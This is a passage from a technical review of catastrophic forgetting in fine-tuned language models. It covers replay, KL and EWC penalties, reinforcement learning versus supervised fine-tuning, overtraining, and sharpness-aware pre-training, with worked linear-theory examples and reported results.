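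*Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2020) treats penalties such as EWC as second-order approximations of the old task's loss. These approximations are accurate only near θ₀, whereas replay measures the loss itself at any weights. Replay also needs stored or generated text instead of a very large matrix.

A KL penalty on the fine-tuning inputs has a different effect, because H₂ then takes the place of H₁. If θ̂ is the fully fine-tuned solution, the penalised solution is

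θ = θ₀ + (θ̂ − θ₀)/(1 + μ)

This is weight averaging with τ = 1/(1 + μ), so it gives no extra protection to weights that the new data barely cover.

Such penalties have had uneven results in language models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports fine-tuning chat models on invented news articles. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the maths score fell from 37.2 to 23.9 with plain fine-tuning, but only to 36.2 with a KL penalty. For the 7-billion-weight version, the score fell from 49.9 to 24.5 without the penalty and to 27.6 with it. An 8-billion-weight Llama model lost more of its instruction following with the penalty than without it.

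### Two replay losses with the same average gradient

Marek and colleagues added a replay term to the fine-tuning loss and compared two versions of it. One is the ordinary next-token loss on replay text. The other is the KL divergence, on the same text, from the base model's token probabilities to those of the model being fine-tuned.

If the base model wrote the text, the KL divergence and the next-token loss agree on average, up to a constant. The KL divergence is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over texts x that the base model generates, where p and q are the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to the whole text. Fine-tuning can't change the log p(x) term, and the average of −log q(x) is the next-token loss.

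The KL and next-token losses can still give very different gradients on a single batch. At the start of fine-tuning, the model is identical to the pre-trained one, so the KL gradient is exactly zero. The next-token loss, however, treats each sampled token as the only correct answer. If two tokens are equally likely, it pushes the model toward whichever one is in the sample. These pushes cancel out over many samples, but some noise remains in a small batch. By default, the replay batches were a quarter of the size of the downstream ones.

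This noise has a counterpart in the one-weight model. With four fine-tuning measurements at x = 1, noise variance 2 and ζ = 1, adding two replay examples labelled with the base model's exact predictions is equivalent to an anchored penalty of λ = 2. The upstream error is then 0.667 and the downstream error 0.333. If the two labels contain noise of variance 2, both errors rise by 0.111. Drawing many fresh labels and giving each less weight removes this extra variance.

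### Replay text that the model writes itself

Marek and colleagues first trained a model of 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new task, the model could still do all of them.

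They then trained their 205-million-weight model on 30 billion tokens of general text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least with KL replay, whether the replayed text was real pre-training data or generated by the model itself. Next-token replay was only slightly worse. With LoRA, the model learned less than with plain fine-tuning but forgot more. However, all the methods used the same very small learning rate, 0.00001, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned LoRA would perform.

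Generating replay text is harder with a chat model, because it was later trained to answer prompts rather than write them. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages resembling pre-training data, including the start of a clinical trial report, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code.

They fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they computed it on text the model had generated or on text from OLMo 3's pre-training data, which stood in for Llama's unpublished data. Training on the OLMo text with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay.

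In the linear version of replay, the inputs determine which directions the penalty protects, and the labels determine where it pulls the weights. This explains why the same text can help with the KL loss and harm with the next-token loss. With the KL loss, the OLMo text supplies only inputs, so the penalty stays centred on Llama's own weights. The next-token loss also takes its labels from the text, so the model has to learn a second new distribution alongside Verilog.

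### When the model has no room left

In linear regression without noise, a full-matrix penalty prevents forgetting if some set of weights fits both tasks. If no such weights exist, replay can't help in the same way. Marek and colleagues produced this situation by training a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight. Modern language models typically store 2 to 4 bits per weight, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for this model.

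One model, fine-tuned on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text, got worse at English with every gain in Spanish. Another, with 20 training tokens per weight, improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. In a further comparison, each model was trained to a fixed Spanish loss under KL penalties of different strengths. With a weak penalty, every model reached that loss, but forgetting was severe. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data.

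Among models with the same pre-training loss, larger ones forgot less. Replay reduced forgetting more than size did, and removed most of it even in small models. Marek and colleagues did not measure stored information directly, so the role of limited capacity is inferred from model size and training length. Long pre-training could also make a model easier to damage for other reasons.

Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models with the same English loss until they reached the same Spanish loss, and found less forgetting at lower fine-tuning learning rates. Once the rate was low enough, reducing it further gave little extra benefit, and the number of steps needed grew in inverse proportion to the rate, as in linear regression with small steps. With replay, they could use a high learning rate and reach the target Spanish loss much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate would otherwise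 cause.

Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million weights and a single new task. Only the Verilog test used a model with more than a billion weights.

### How much pre-training data is enough

Bethune and colleagues measured the effect of replay in 1,500 fine-tuning runs, covering five model sizes, five amounts of fine-tuning data, five replay shares and twelve kinds of text. They used real pre-training text and the next-token loss. Writing N for the number of weights, D for the number of fine-tuning tokens and r for the share of pre-training data in the mixture, they fitted

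pre-training loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Br)N)^α + E

with separate constants for each kind of text. The constant B measures how effective replay is, and ranges from 263 for court opinions to 9,135 for generated maths problems. The table gives the rise in pre-training loss that the published constants imply for 30 million fine-tuning tokens.

| Fine-tuning text | Weights | No replay | 1% replay | 5% replay |
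|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Scientific papers | 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Maths problems | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Maths problems | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | 41 million | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia | 1.27 billion | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting. By their formula, it removes about 96% of the term that replay can affect for maths problems, but only half of it for Wikipedia. The floor of 0.05 to 0.06 is the constant E, which they attribute to the learning rate. Fine-tuning at a constant rate undoes some of the benefit of gradually reducing the learning rate at the end of pre-training, and would do so even on pure pre-training data.

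The amount of replayed text is small. In one run on the smallest model, the best checkpoint came after only about 600,000 replayed tokens. Repeating a very small replay set worked when fine-tuning was short, but in longer runs the model memorised the set and forgot more of everything else.

The fitted formula has an average error of 0.49% across the twelve kinds of text. Constants fitted on models with up to 334 million weights and up to 3 million fine-tuning tokens also predicted the results for larger models and datasets, with an error of 0.83%. These percentages are relative to the whole loss, so an error of 0.49% on a loss of 3 is about 0.015. That is negligible next to a rise of 0.68 but about a fifth of a rise of 0.07.

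In the linear model, a 1% share is effective only in some directions. The table shows how much of the full step and how much of the forgetting remain along an axis, depending on how important that axis is to the new data compared with the old.

| Downstream importance relative to upstream, H₂/H₁ | Fraction of the full step | Share of forgetting left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
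| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If this carries over to language models, the success of 1% replay suggests that much of their forgetting occurs in directions that matter at least a hundred times less to the new data than to the old. The damage Han and colleagues found to output weights for tokens that rarely occur in Korean text is an example.

In the fitted formula, forgetting also grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, although more data should reduce upstream variance. The one-weight model accounts for this, because Bethune and colleagues stop each run at the lowest held-out downstream loss. At the best downstream step, p* = ζ/(ζ + v), the upstream error is ζ²/(ζ + v). With ζ = 1, four times as much data reduces v from 2 to 0.5 and doubles forgetting from 0.33 to 0.67. The best step toward the new task is longer when v is lower, and the extra bias outweighs the reduction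 in variance. Forgetting can't exceed ζ in the one-weight model, whereas the fitted formula has no upper limit.

### Better results on the new task

Replay sometimes improves the downstream task too. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned on 900,000 tokens of company emails, mixing in a little pre-training text lowered the loss on held-out emails, but too much raised it. The effect was strongest in small models. But across all their runs, the share of pre-training text made little difference, so they left it out of their formula for downstream loss.

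Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured this gain in models with 150 million weights, fine-tuned on 4 million tokens of target data. They calculated how many times as much target data plain fine-tuning would need to match the result. The answer was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for maths and 1.09 for code (a figure caption gives 1.87 for maths). Total training steps stayed the same, so replay during fine-tuning replaced some of the earlier pre-training.

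We would expect these gains if replay reduces downstream variance. They appear when target data are scarce, and in the linear theory the best penalty, σ²/ζ, is stronger when the tasks are closer. Likewise, the three targets tolerated more replay the more they resembled the general web text, from code at the low end to instruction data at the high end. Restarting the optimiser and learning rate before fine-tuning does not explain the benefit, which persisted when Kotha and Liang removed the restart.

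Replay stopped helping when three quarters of the target data was moved into pre-training, which does not obviously follow from the variance explanation. Neither study measured the variance directly by fine-tuning several models on separate samples of target data.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on 8-billion-weight Llama models, using public datasets in place of the unpublished original training data. Replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

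### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Replay constrains outputs by adding text. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning constrains them without any extra term, because the model trains on answers it generated itself. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, using a 3-billion-weight Qwen chat model for maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model for picking up a can. On the language tasks they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

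They trained dozens of models under different settings and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and scores on unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy rose, those scores stayed almost level with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on maths. Larger Qwen models, up to 14 billion weights, had the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that larger models kept more of their earlier-learned behaviour at a given KL divergence.

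To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on clothing images and handwritten digits together, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even number, so many different output distributions could achieve 100% accuracy. Suppose the network gives one such image a 30% chance of "0", a 30% chance of "4" and a 40% chance of odd labels. Reinforcement learning tends to raise "0" and "4" to 50% each, while supervised training on examples that always use "0" pushes that label to 100%. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned to the base distribution is 0.51 in the first case and 1.20 in the second.

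They prove that policy gradient, the method underlying GRPO, converges to whichever perfectly accurate distribution has the smallest such divergence. The proof assumes a right-or-wrong reward and a family of distributions with a particular geometry that neural networks generally lack.

An experiment suggests that forgetting depends on the output distribution a model learns rather than on the training algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning forgot less than reinforcement learning when its labels came from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

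Shenfeld and colleagues propose as an empirical law that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiments and 71% in the language models. Developers could use it to predict forgetting without any upstream data.

### Why divergence on the new task can mislead

If the pre-trained weights are exactly right, forgetting in linear regression is (θ − θ₀)ᵀH₁(θ − θ₀). The KL divergence on new-task inputs is proportional to the same expression with H₂ in place of H₁. The two measures rank models the same way if the covariances are proportional, but can otherwise rank them differently. In the earlier example with a strong and a weak direction, the mean squared change in predictions on new-task inputs is 0.72 for the best weight average and 0.81 for the best anchored penalty. Yet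 forgetting is 2.89 for the average and 1.00 for the penalty.

A divergence measured on upstream inputs does limit forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if a reward between 0 and 1 is given at the end of each answer, the average reward on old-task prompts can fall by at most the square root of half the KL divergence on those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 limits the fall to 0.1. The bound can become weak for long answers because the divergences at each token add up. A thousand tokens at 0.001 each allow a fall of 0.71.

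During reinforcement learning, a model can also lose abilities within the task it is training on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks prompts during GRPO training on maths and coding, and reports that replay reduced the ability losses that the model had not recovered from.

### A competing explanation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained chat models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested them on the other tasks as well as mathematics and safety. The table gives the percentage points gained on the target task and the average loss on the others.

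| Model and target | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
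| Qwen 2.5 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of the drops in performance after supervised training may be due to format. After supervised training on puzzles, Llama's win rate in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero, which looks more like the result of giving the wrong kind of reply than of losing knowledge.

Chen and colleagues explain the gap by how the two methods treat a distribution with several peaks. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's, which heavily penalises missing any answer in the data. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, which lets the model concentrate on some good answers. If the model has only one peak, learning the new task moves that peak away from the old one, and in their simulation the supervised objective lost slightly less of the old peak than reinforcement learning did (0.64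 compared with 0.70). If the model starts with a separate peak near the new task, reinforcement learning moves that peak and leaves the old one largely intact, while the supervised objective lost 0.12 of the old peak. When the new task was far enough away, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses similar mixtures. Its reinforcement-learning target includes the old behaviour, which partly guarantees the result that this behaviour survives. For supervised training, mixing in a share of old samples preserves exactly that share of the old behaviour. Replaying 1% old samples would then preserve 1% of the old behaviour, far less than Bethune and colleagues observed. A likely reason is that the preceding text usually indicates which kind of document a language model is processing, so the two behaviours don't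 compete for the same probability.

Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. both attribute the advantage to on-policy data, which consists of answers sampled from the model as it trains. Shenfeld et al. found that methods without negative examples forgot as little as GRPO, as long as they used on-policy data. Chen et al. ruled out the optional KL penalty as the main cause because removing it made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

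They disagree about whether KL divergence explains the result. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, tasks and methods. Llama-3.2-1B lost about as much after supervised training on instructions (26.2 points) as after training on its own puzzle answers (25.3 points), but the divergence was 61 in the first case and 797 in the second. Puzzles may require longer answers, which could account for some of the difference in divergence.

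By Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma, sampling answers from the base model and keeping the correct ones gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model. Chen and colleagues trained on such samples, using up to five per prompt. The small Llama model still lost 34.6 points after training on general knowledge, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Its divergence from the base model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so it did not end up near the distribution that the samples came from.

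One possible reason is that a model trained for two passes over a few sampled answers also learns random features of those samples. The forgetting would then be partly upstream variance, and averaging models trained on separate sets of samples would reduce it. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass greatly reduced forgetting, but it also changed the distribution the model learns from, so the reduction can't be attributed to less noise alone.

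Noise can't be the whole explanation if example answers have a consistent style of their own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a linear classifier that learns correct answers in a task-specific style. Fitting the style shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks even with no sampling noise, so the shift is upstream bias in the terms used here. Shenfeld and colleagues took their supervised maths and chemistry answers from other companies' models, so their comparison could include this effect.

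### Divergence and internal circuits

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train separate copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions. They compared the models' circuits, the sets of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) used to answer the questions. About 68% of the base model's circuit remained after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning. The model trained by reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its KL divergence from the base model was larger.

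KL divergence alone therefore did not predict which model forgot more. Rojas Nunez and colleagues did not directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' law, however, because they measured divergence on upstream tasks rather than on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared stopping after supervised training with continuing with reinforcement learning. They located the circuits with chemistry questions, so the overlap does not directly measure how well the circuits for other abilities survived.

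### What survives when a model learns to translate

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, compared eleven methods that use three kinds of anchor: additional data, the model's outputs on the fine-tuning text, and the base model's weights. They began with a 1-billion-weight Llama chat model and three language pairs. Plain fine-tuning reduced the average score on eight general benchmarks by 6.3 to 8.1 points, while the best settings of EWC kept the reduction to 2.5 points or less.

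They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. Besides the general benchmarks, they tested whether the model could still follow instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length. The table gives the average score for each of these two sets of tests. Translation quality was almost the same for all the fine-tuned models shown.

| Method | General benchmarks | Translation instructions |
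|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| General instruction data mixed in | 60.0 | 34.5 |
| General and translation-instruction data mixed in | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with different prompt wording | 60.9 | 33.7 |
| EWC, importance from general data | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| EWC, importance from translation instructions | 58.1 | 34.8 |
| KL penalty on translation text | 57.8 | 32.1 |
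| LoRA | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| Selective decay toward the base weights | 60.2 | 53.3 |

EWC preserved nearly all of the model's general ability but little of its ability to follow translation instructions, even when Scholz and colleagues estimated the importance weights from examples of those instructions. They suggest that following the instructions depends on the same weights as translation itself, which a million sentence pairs push throughout training. The linear theory predicts the same failure. Where the new data provide abundant information, a moderate penalty hardly shortens the step, and the forgetting there is mostly bias. Performance on the general benchmarks apparently depends more on weights that the translation data push only weakly.

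The KL penalty barely improved either average. It constrained the model only on translation inputs, where the model has to change, and did not directly limit its answers to other prompts. Selective decay, which pulls a group of weights back only when its update seems to be moving toward higher loss, did better on translation instructions than any other method that used no examples of them. Scholz and colleagues did not isolate the reason.

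Mixing in just 1,600 examples of formality and gender instructions restored most of the lost ability, but only for what the examples covered. With gender examples alone, accuracy on gender was 77.9%, compared with 17.8% after plain fine-tuning, while accuracy on formality was 53.7%, slightly below plain fine-tuning's 56.1%. The benefit disappeared when the training prompts were worded differently from the test prompts. The model had learned to respond to particular prompts instead of keeping its general ability to follow such instructions.

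Scholz and colleagues mixed in general data from a public collection of instructions and answers, not from Llama's own outputs. Marek and colleagues' Verilog experiment suggests that this choice can make replay look less effective than it is. In that experiment, next-token training on another model's data increased forgetting, while a KL penalty on the same text nearly removed it. None of the eleven methods applied a KL penalty to additional prompts or used self-generated text. But a model given only an opening marker would rarely write a request for a formal translation, so protecting that ability would probably still require prompts that ask for it in many different ways.

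## How pre-training changes the cost of the same update

Penalties and replay protect a model during fine-tuning, but how much protection it needs depends partly on its pre-training. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ. As in the derivation of EWC, the slope of the upstream loss is close to zero after long pre-training, so Watts and colleagues keep only the second-order term:

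forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

Here the matrix H is the curvature of the upstream loss, ‖Δ‖² is the squared distance the weights move, and κ is the curvature along Δ. For squared error in linear regression, H equals 2H₁, so the factor of ½ cancels and the formula is exact.

In the one-weight model with ζ = 1, v = 0.5 and p = 2/3, the upstream bias is 0.444 and the upstream variance is 0.222. Doubling the curvature doubles these to 0.889 and 0.444 but doesn't change the update or the downstream error. Shrinking the step to p = 0.47 would return forgetting to its old level but raise the downstream error from 0.333 to 0.391.

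In linear regression, the curvature depends only on the inputs, so longer pre-training on the same kind of data cannot change it. In a network, the curvature also depends on the weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Adding 0.1 to a changes the output by 0.1 times the input when b = 1 and by 0.3 times the input when b = 3, so the same update makes the squared change nine times as large when b = 3.

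### Catastrophic overtraining

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues report that longer pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, saved after 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens of pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model improved steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint. For each checkpoint, they chose the fine-tuning learning rate that gave the best downstream score.

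After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and replies, the model pre-trained on 3.1 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.4-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges the replies. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the checkpoint pre-trained on half as many tokens. When Springer and colleagues trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, image scores kept improving with longer pre-training, but scores on some text benchmarks fell.

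The decline in OLMo-1B appears only after 2.5 trillion tokens, so the evidence for it comes from the last checkpoint. That checkpoint also had the lowest pre-training learning rate, because the rate fell throughout the run. OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may therefore reach the problem later. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900 per weight.

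### The same disturbance at different stages

To separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the final learning rate, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

The first experiment added Gaussian noise to the pre-trained weights. For a fixed amount of noise, perplexity on pre-training text rose more in models that had trained longer. As pre-training continued, the perplexity of the noisy models fell while the base model was improving faster than its sensitivity to noise was growing, and then rose. With more noise, the rise began after fewer pre-training tokens.

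This experiment isolates something like upstream variance, since the noise averages to zero. By the second-order formula, noise of variance u in every weight raises the upstream loss on average by half of u times the sum of the curvatures along all axes. Fine-tuning moves the weights in particular directions, where the curvature may be far from the average, so a model whose loss rises little under noise may still forget a lot when fine-tuned.

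Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate nevertheless gave the same pattern. Upstream perplexity rose more after longer pre-training, while the distance the weights moved depended mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the number of pre-training tokens. In the formula, this means that longer pre-training increased κ but barely changed ‖Δ‖².

Developers normally tune the learning rate, which can hide the effect. Even with tuning, upstream perplexity got worse after long pre-training for four of the six datasets in the main comparison (maths, Python code, film reviews and textual entailment), and downstream perplexity got worse for two (entailment and question classification). According to Springer and colleagues, the outcome depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning learning rate falls as pre-training gets longer. If that rate stays constant, performance on both the upstream and downstream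 tasks eventually gets worse. If it falls slowly, downstream performance can keep improving while upstream performance gets worse. If it falls quickly, neither gets worse.

### A model that learns one feature at a time

Springer and colleagues also prove that overtraining can occur in a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two matrices in turn. When its weights start out tiny, such a network learns the features of the task (the singular values of the correct matrix) one at a time, from largest to smallest.

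Learning a feature of size σ removes σ² from the upstream loss. It also makes the network more sensitive, because each layer now contains a factor of √σ that multiplies any noise in the other layer. Noise therefore adds cσ to the loss, where c is twice the noise variance times the number of inputs, and the net change is

σ(c − σ)

With c = 1, learning a feature of size 4 lowers the noisy network's loss by 12. Learning a feature of size 0.5 raises it by 0.25, although it lowers the undisturbed network's loss by the same amount. Pre-training learns small features last, so longer pre-training eventually raises the noisy network's loss if the noise level c exceeds the size of the smallest feature, but otherwise every extra feature lowers it.

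The downstream task has the same features as the upstream task, but in different sizes. Suppose a feature has size 1 upstream and 3 downstream. If pre-training stopped before learning it, both of its factors are zero, so their gradients are also zero and fine-tuning doesn't change them. The upstream error from the missing feature is then 1. If pre-training did learn the feature, fine-tuning moves it from 1 to 3, and the upstream error is 4. With a downstream size of 1.5, the error would be only 0.25, so learning the feature would have reduced the upstream error. Without a penalty, learning a feature leads to a higher upstream error after fine-tuning when its downstream size is more than twice its upstream size. The formal theorem uses a factor of four to allow for approximation errors.

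With an anchored penalty, fine-tuning moves the feature 1/(1 + λ) of the way toward its downstream target. With λ = 3 the feature stops at 1.5, which again makes the longer pre-training worthwhile upstream but leaves a downstream error of 2.25. Springer and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off, in which stronger penalties delay overtraining but make the downstream task harder to learn.

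The labels in this fine-tuning theorem contain no noise, so all the forgetting is upstream bias. The theorem only partly explains the experiments. In the theorem, longer pre-training increases forgetting because fine-tuning changes more features and so moves the weights further, but in the experiments the distance barely depended on pre-training. The theorem also can't explain the lower AlpacaEval scores. In its model, longer pre-training always reduces the downstream error, since fine-tuning can adapt a feature to the downstream task, at least partly, whenever pre-training has learned it, but not otherwise.

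### Two learning rates with opposite effects

Rofin and colleagues tested whether learning rates explain the growing sensitivity. They fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each at different constant rates and compared them at equal training loss. Runs with higher rates lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks. Their internal features also drifted further from the base model's, as measured by the angle between the main directions in which the two models' activations vary.

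This would be impossible in linear regression with small steps, because two runs from the same start that reach the same training loss have the same weights. To explain the difference, Rofin and colleagues point out that the feature drift in each step grows in proportion to the step's size, while the reduction in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a step of size α turns the features by α units and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. Lowering the loss by 9 then takes 50 steps of size 0.2, with a total drift of 10, or 18 steps of size 1, with a total drift of 18.

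Starting from a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate. Sharpness usually means the curvature in the steepest direction, though some papers average over directions. Some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates may come from a larger squared distance travelled, ‖Δ‖². Rofin and colleagues argue that distance does not explain the extra forgetting, because all the runs reach the same training loss, but weights at very different distances from the start can fit the data equally well.

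The learning rate during pre-training has the opposite effect. Gradient descent with rate η cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature is above 2/η, because each step overshoots and ends further away than it began. A rate of 0.01 therefore excludes minima with curvature above 200, and lowering it to 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000. In full-batch training, curvature tends to rise to this limit and stay near it. Language models train with Adam on small batches, so the rule need not hold exactly for them.

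Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of five language models by measuring how much small random changes to the weights altered the output probabilities. The learning rate for SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion) stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell at the end. Both models' sharpness stayed level until the rate fell, then rose steeply. For SmolLM3, forgetting and feature drift after 500 steps of fine-tuning also jumped at that point in pre-training.

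Rofin and colleagues directly tested whether lowering the learning rate raises sharpness, but did not find this effect. They continued pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps from a late checkpoint, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness developed similarly in both runs and fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that the change of training data disturbed it, and they do not claim to have shown causation.

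Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They pre-trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights without lowering the learning rate after warm-up. These models could be worse than conventionally trained ones before fine-tuning, but they were consistently better after it, and they had reached flatter minima. The experiment changed the schedule deliberately, but its result is about performance after fine-tuning rather than forgetting.

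Learning-rate decay is unlikely to be the whole cause. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiments, the learning rate decayed from the same peak to zero for every model, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. However, the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, so the schedule may have contributed.

### Pre-training for flatter minima

If an update raises the pre-training loss more when curvature is higher, pre-training could aim for lower curvature. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours minima whose surroundings also have a low loss. For example, a minimum with loss 1.00 and curvature 40 has a loss of 1.05 at a distance of 0.05, while one with loss 1.02 and curvature 10 has a loss of 1.03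 at the same distance. SAM therefore favours the second, although ordinary training would favour the first.

The pre-trained models had 20, 60 and 150 million weights. For the 60-million-weight model, after 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the upstream loss by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with AdamW, the usual optimiser. SAM therefore reduced forgetting by 80% at the same downstream loss. The improvement was smallest for Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that probably resembles the pre-training text more closely than the other datasets do.

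SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even with the same pre-training loss, which suggests that SAM does more than slow pre-training down, an effect similar to stopping it early. Adding EWC during fine-tuning did not remove the difference.

Simpler changes to pre-training had a similar effect. Forgetting fell as the peak learning rate rose to 0.003, ten times the rate that gave the best base model. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training led to the least forgetting, whereas lowering it over the last 20% gave the best base model.

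The gap between SAM and AdamW widened as the number of training tokens grew. But Watts and colleagues used lower peak learning rates for longer runs, from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. According to their own results, lower rates would make the long-trained AdamW models more fragile, so the growth in forgetting cannot be attributed to tokens alone. The SAM runs used the same rates, so the comparison between the optimisers is still fair.

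SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Using it only while the learning rate falls kept much of the benefit for about 10% more compute. Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and used SAM this way for a final 50 billion. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks compared with 43.2 for the version without SAM. But it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on MetaMath (maths problems), 22% less on StackMathQA (maths questions from web forums) and 35% less on Tülu-3. It forgot no less after fine-tuning on MusicPile, a music dataset, and the reason is unknown.

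They also rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The average score fell to 38.9 for the ordinary version and 40.6 for the SAM version, and the SAM version's drop was 40% smaller. Most of that difference comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, where the ordinary version fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM version from 42.5 to 35.2. Without GSM8K, the SAM version's drop would be about 17% smaller.

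Curvature explains these results only roughly. For models fine-tuned on code, Watts and colleagues found that the second-order formula usually overestimated forgetting, and by more after long pre-training or when the fine-tuning learning rate was high. In 30-million-weight models fine-tuned to classify news, Springer and colleagues found that the formula's estimate was well below the real loss after large updates. Both groups found the formula accurate for small updates. Curvature can help explain why one model is more fragile than another, but the formula doesn't reliably predict how much either will forget after a large update.

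### Sharpness or lack of room

Long pre-training could also increase forgetting by leaving the model no spare capacity for the new task. Rofin and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the increase, because forgetting depends on the fine-tuning learning rate even at equal training loss, and a lack of capacity should not depend on step size. For a similar reason, it is hard for capacity to explain the effect of SAM at equal pre-training loss. Noise and rounding also damage long-trained models more, although neither gives the model anything new to store.

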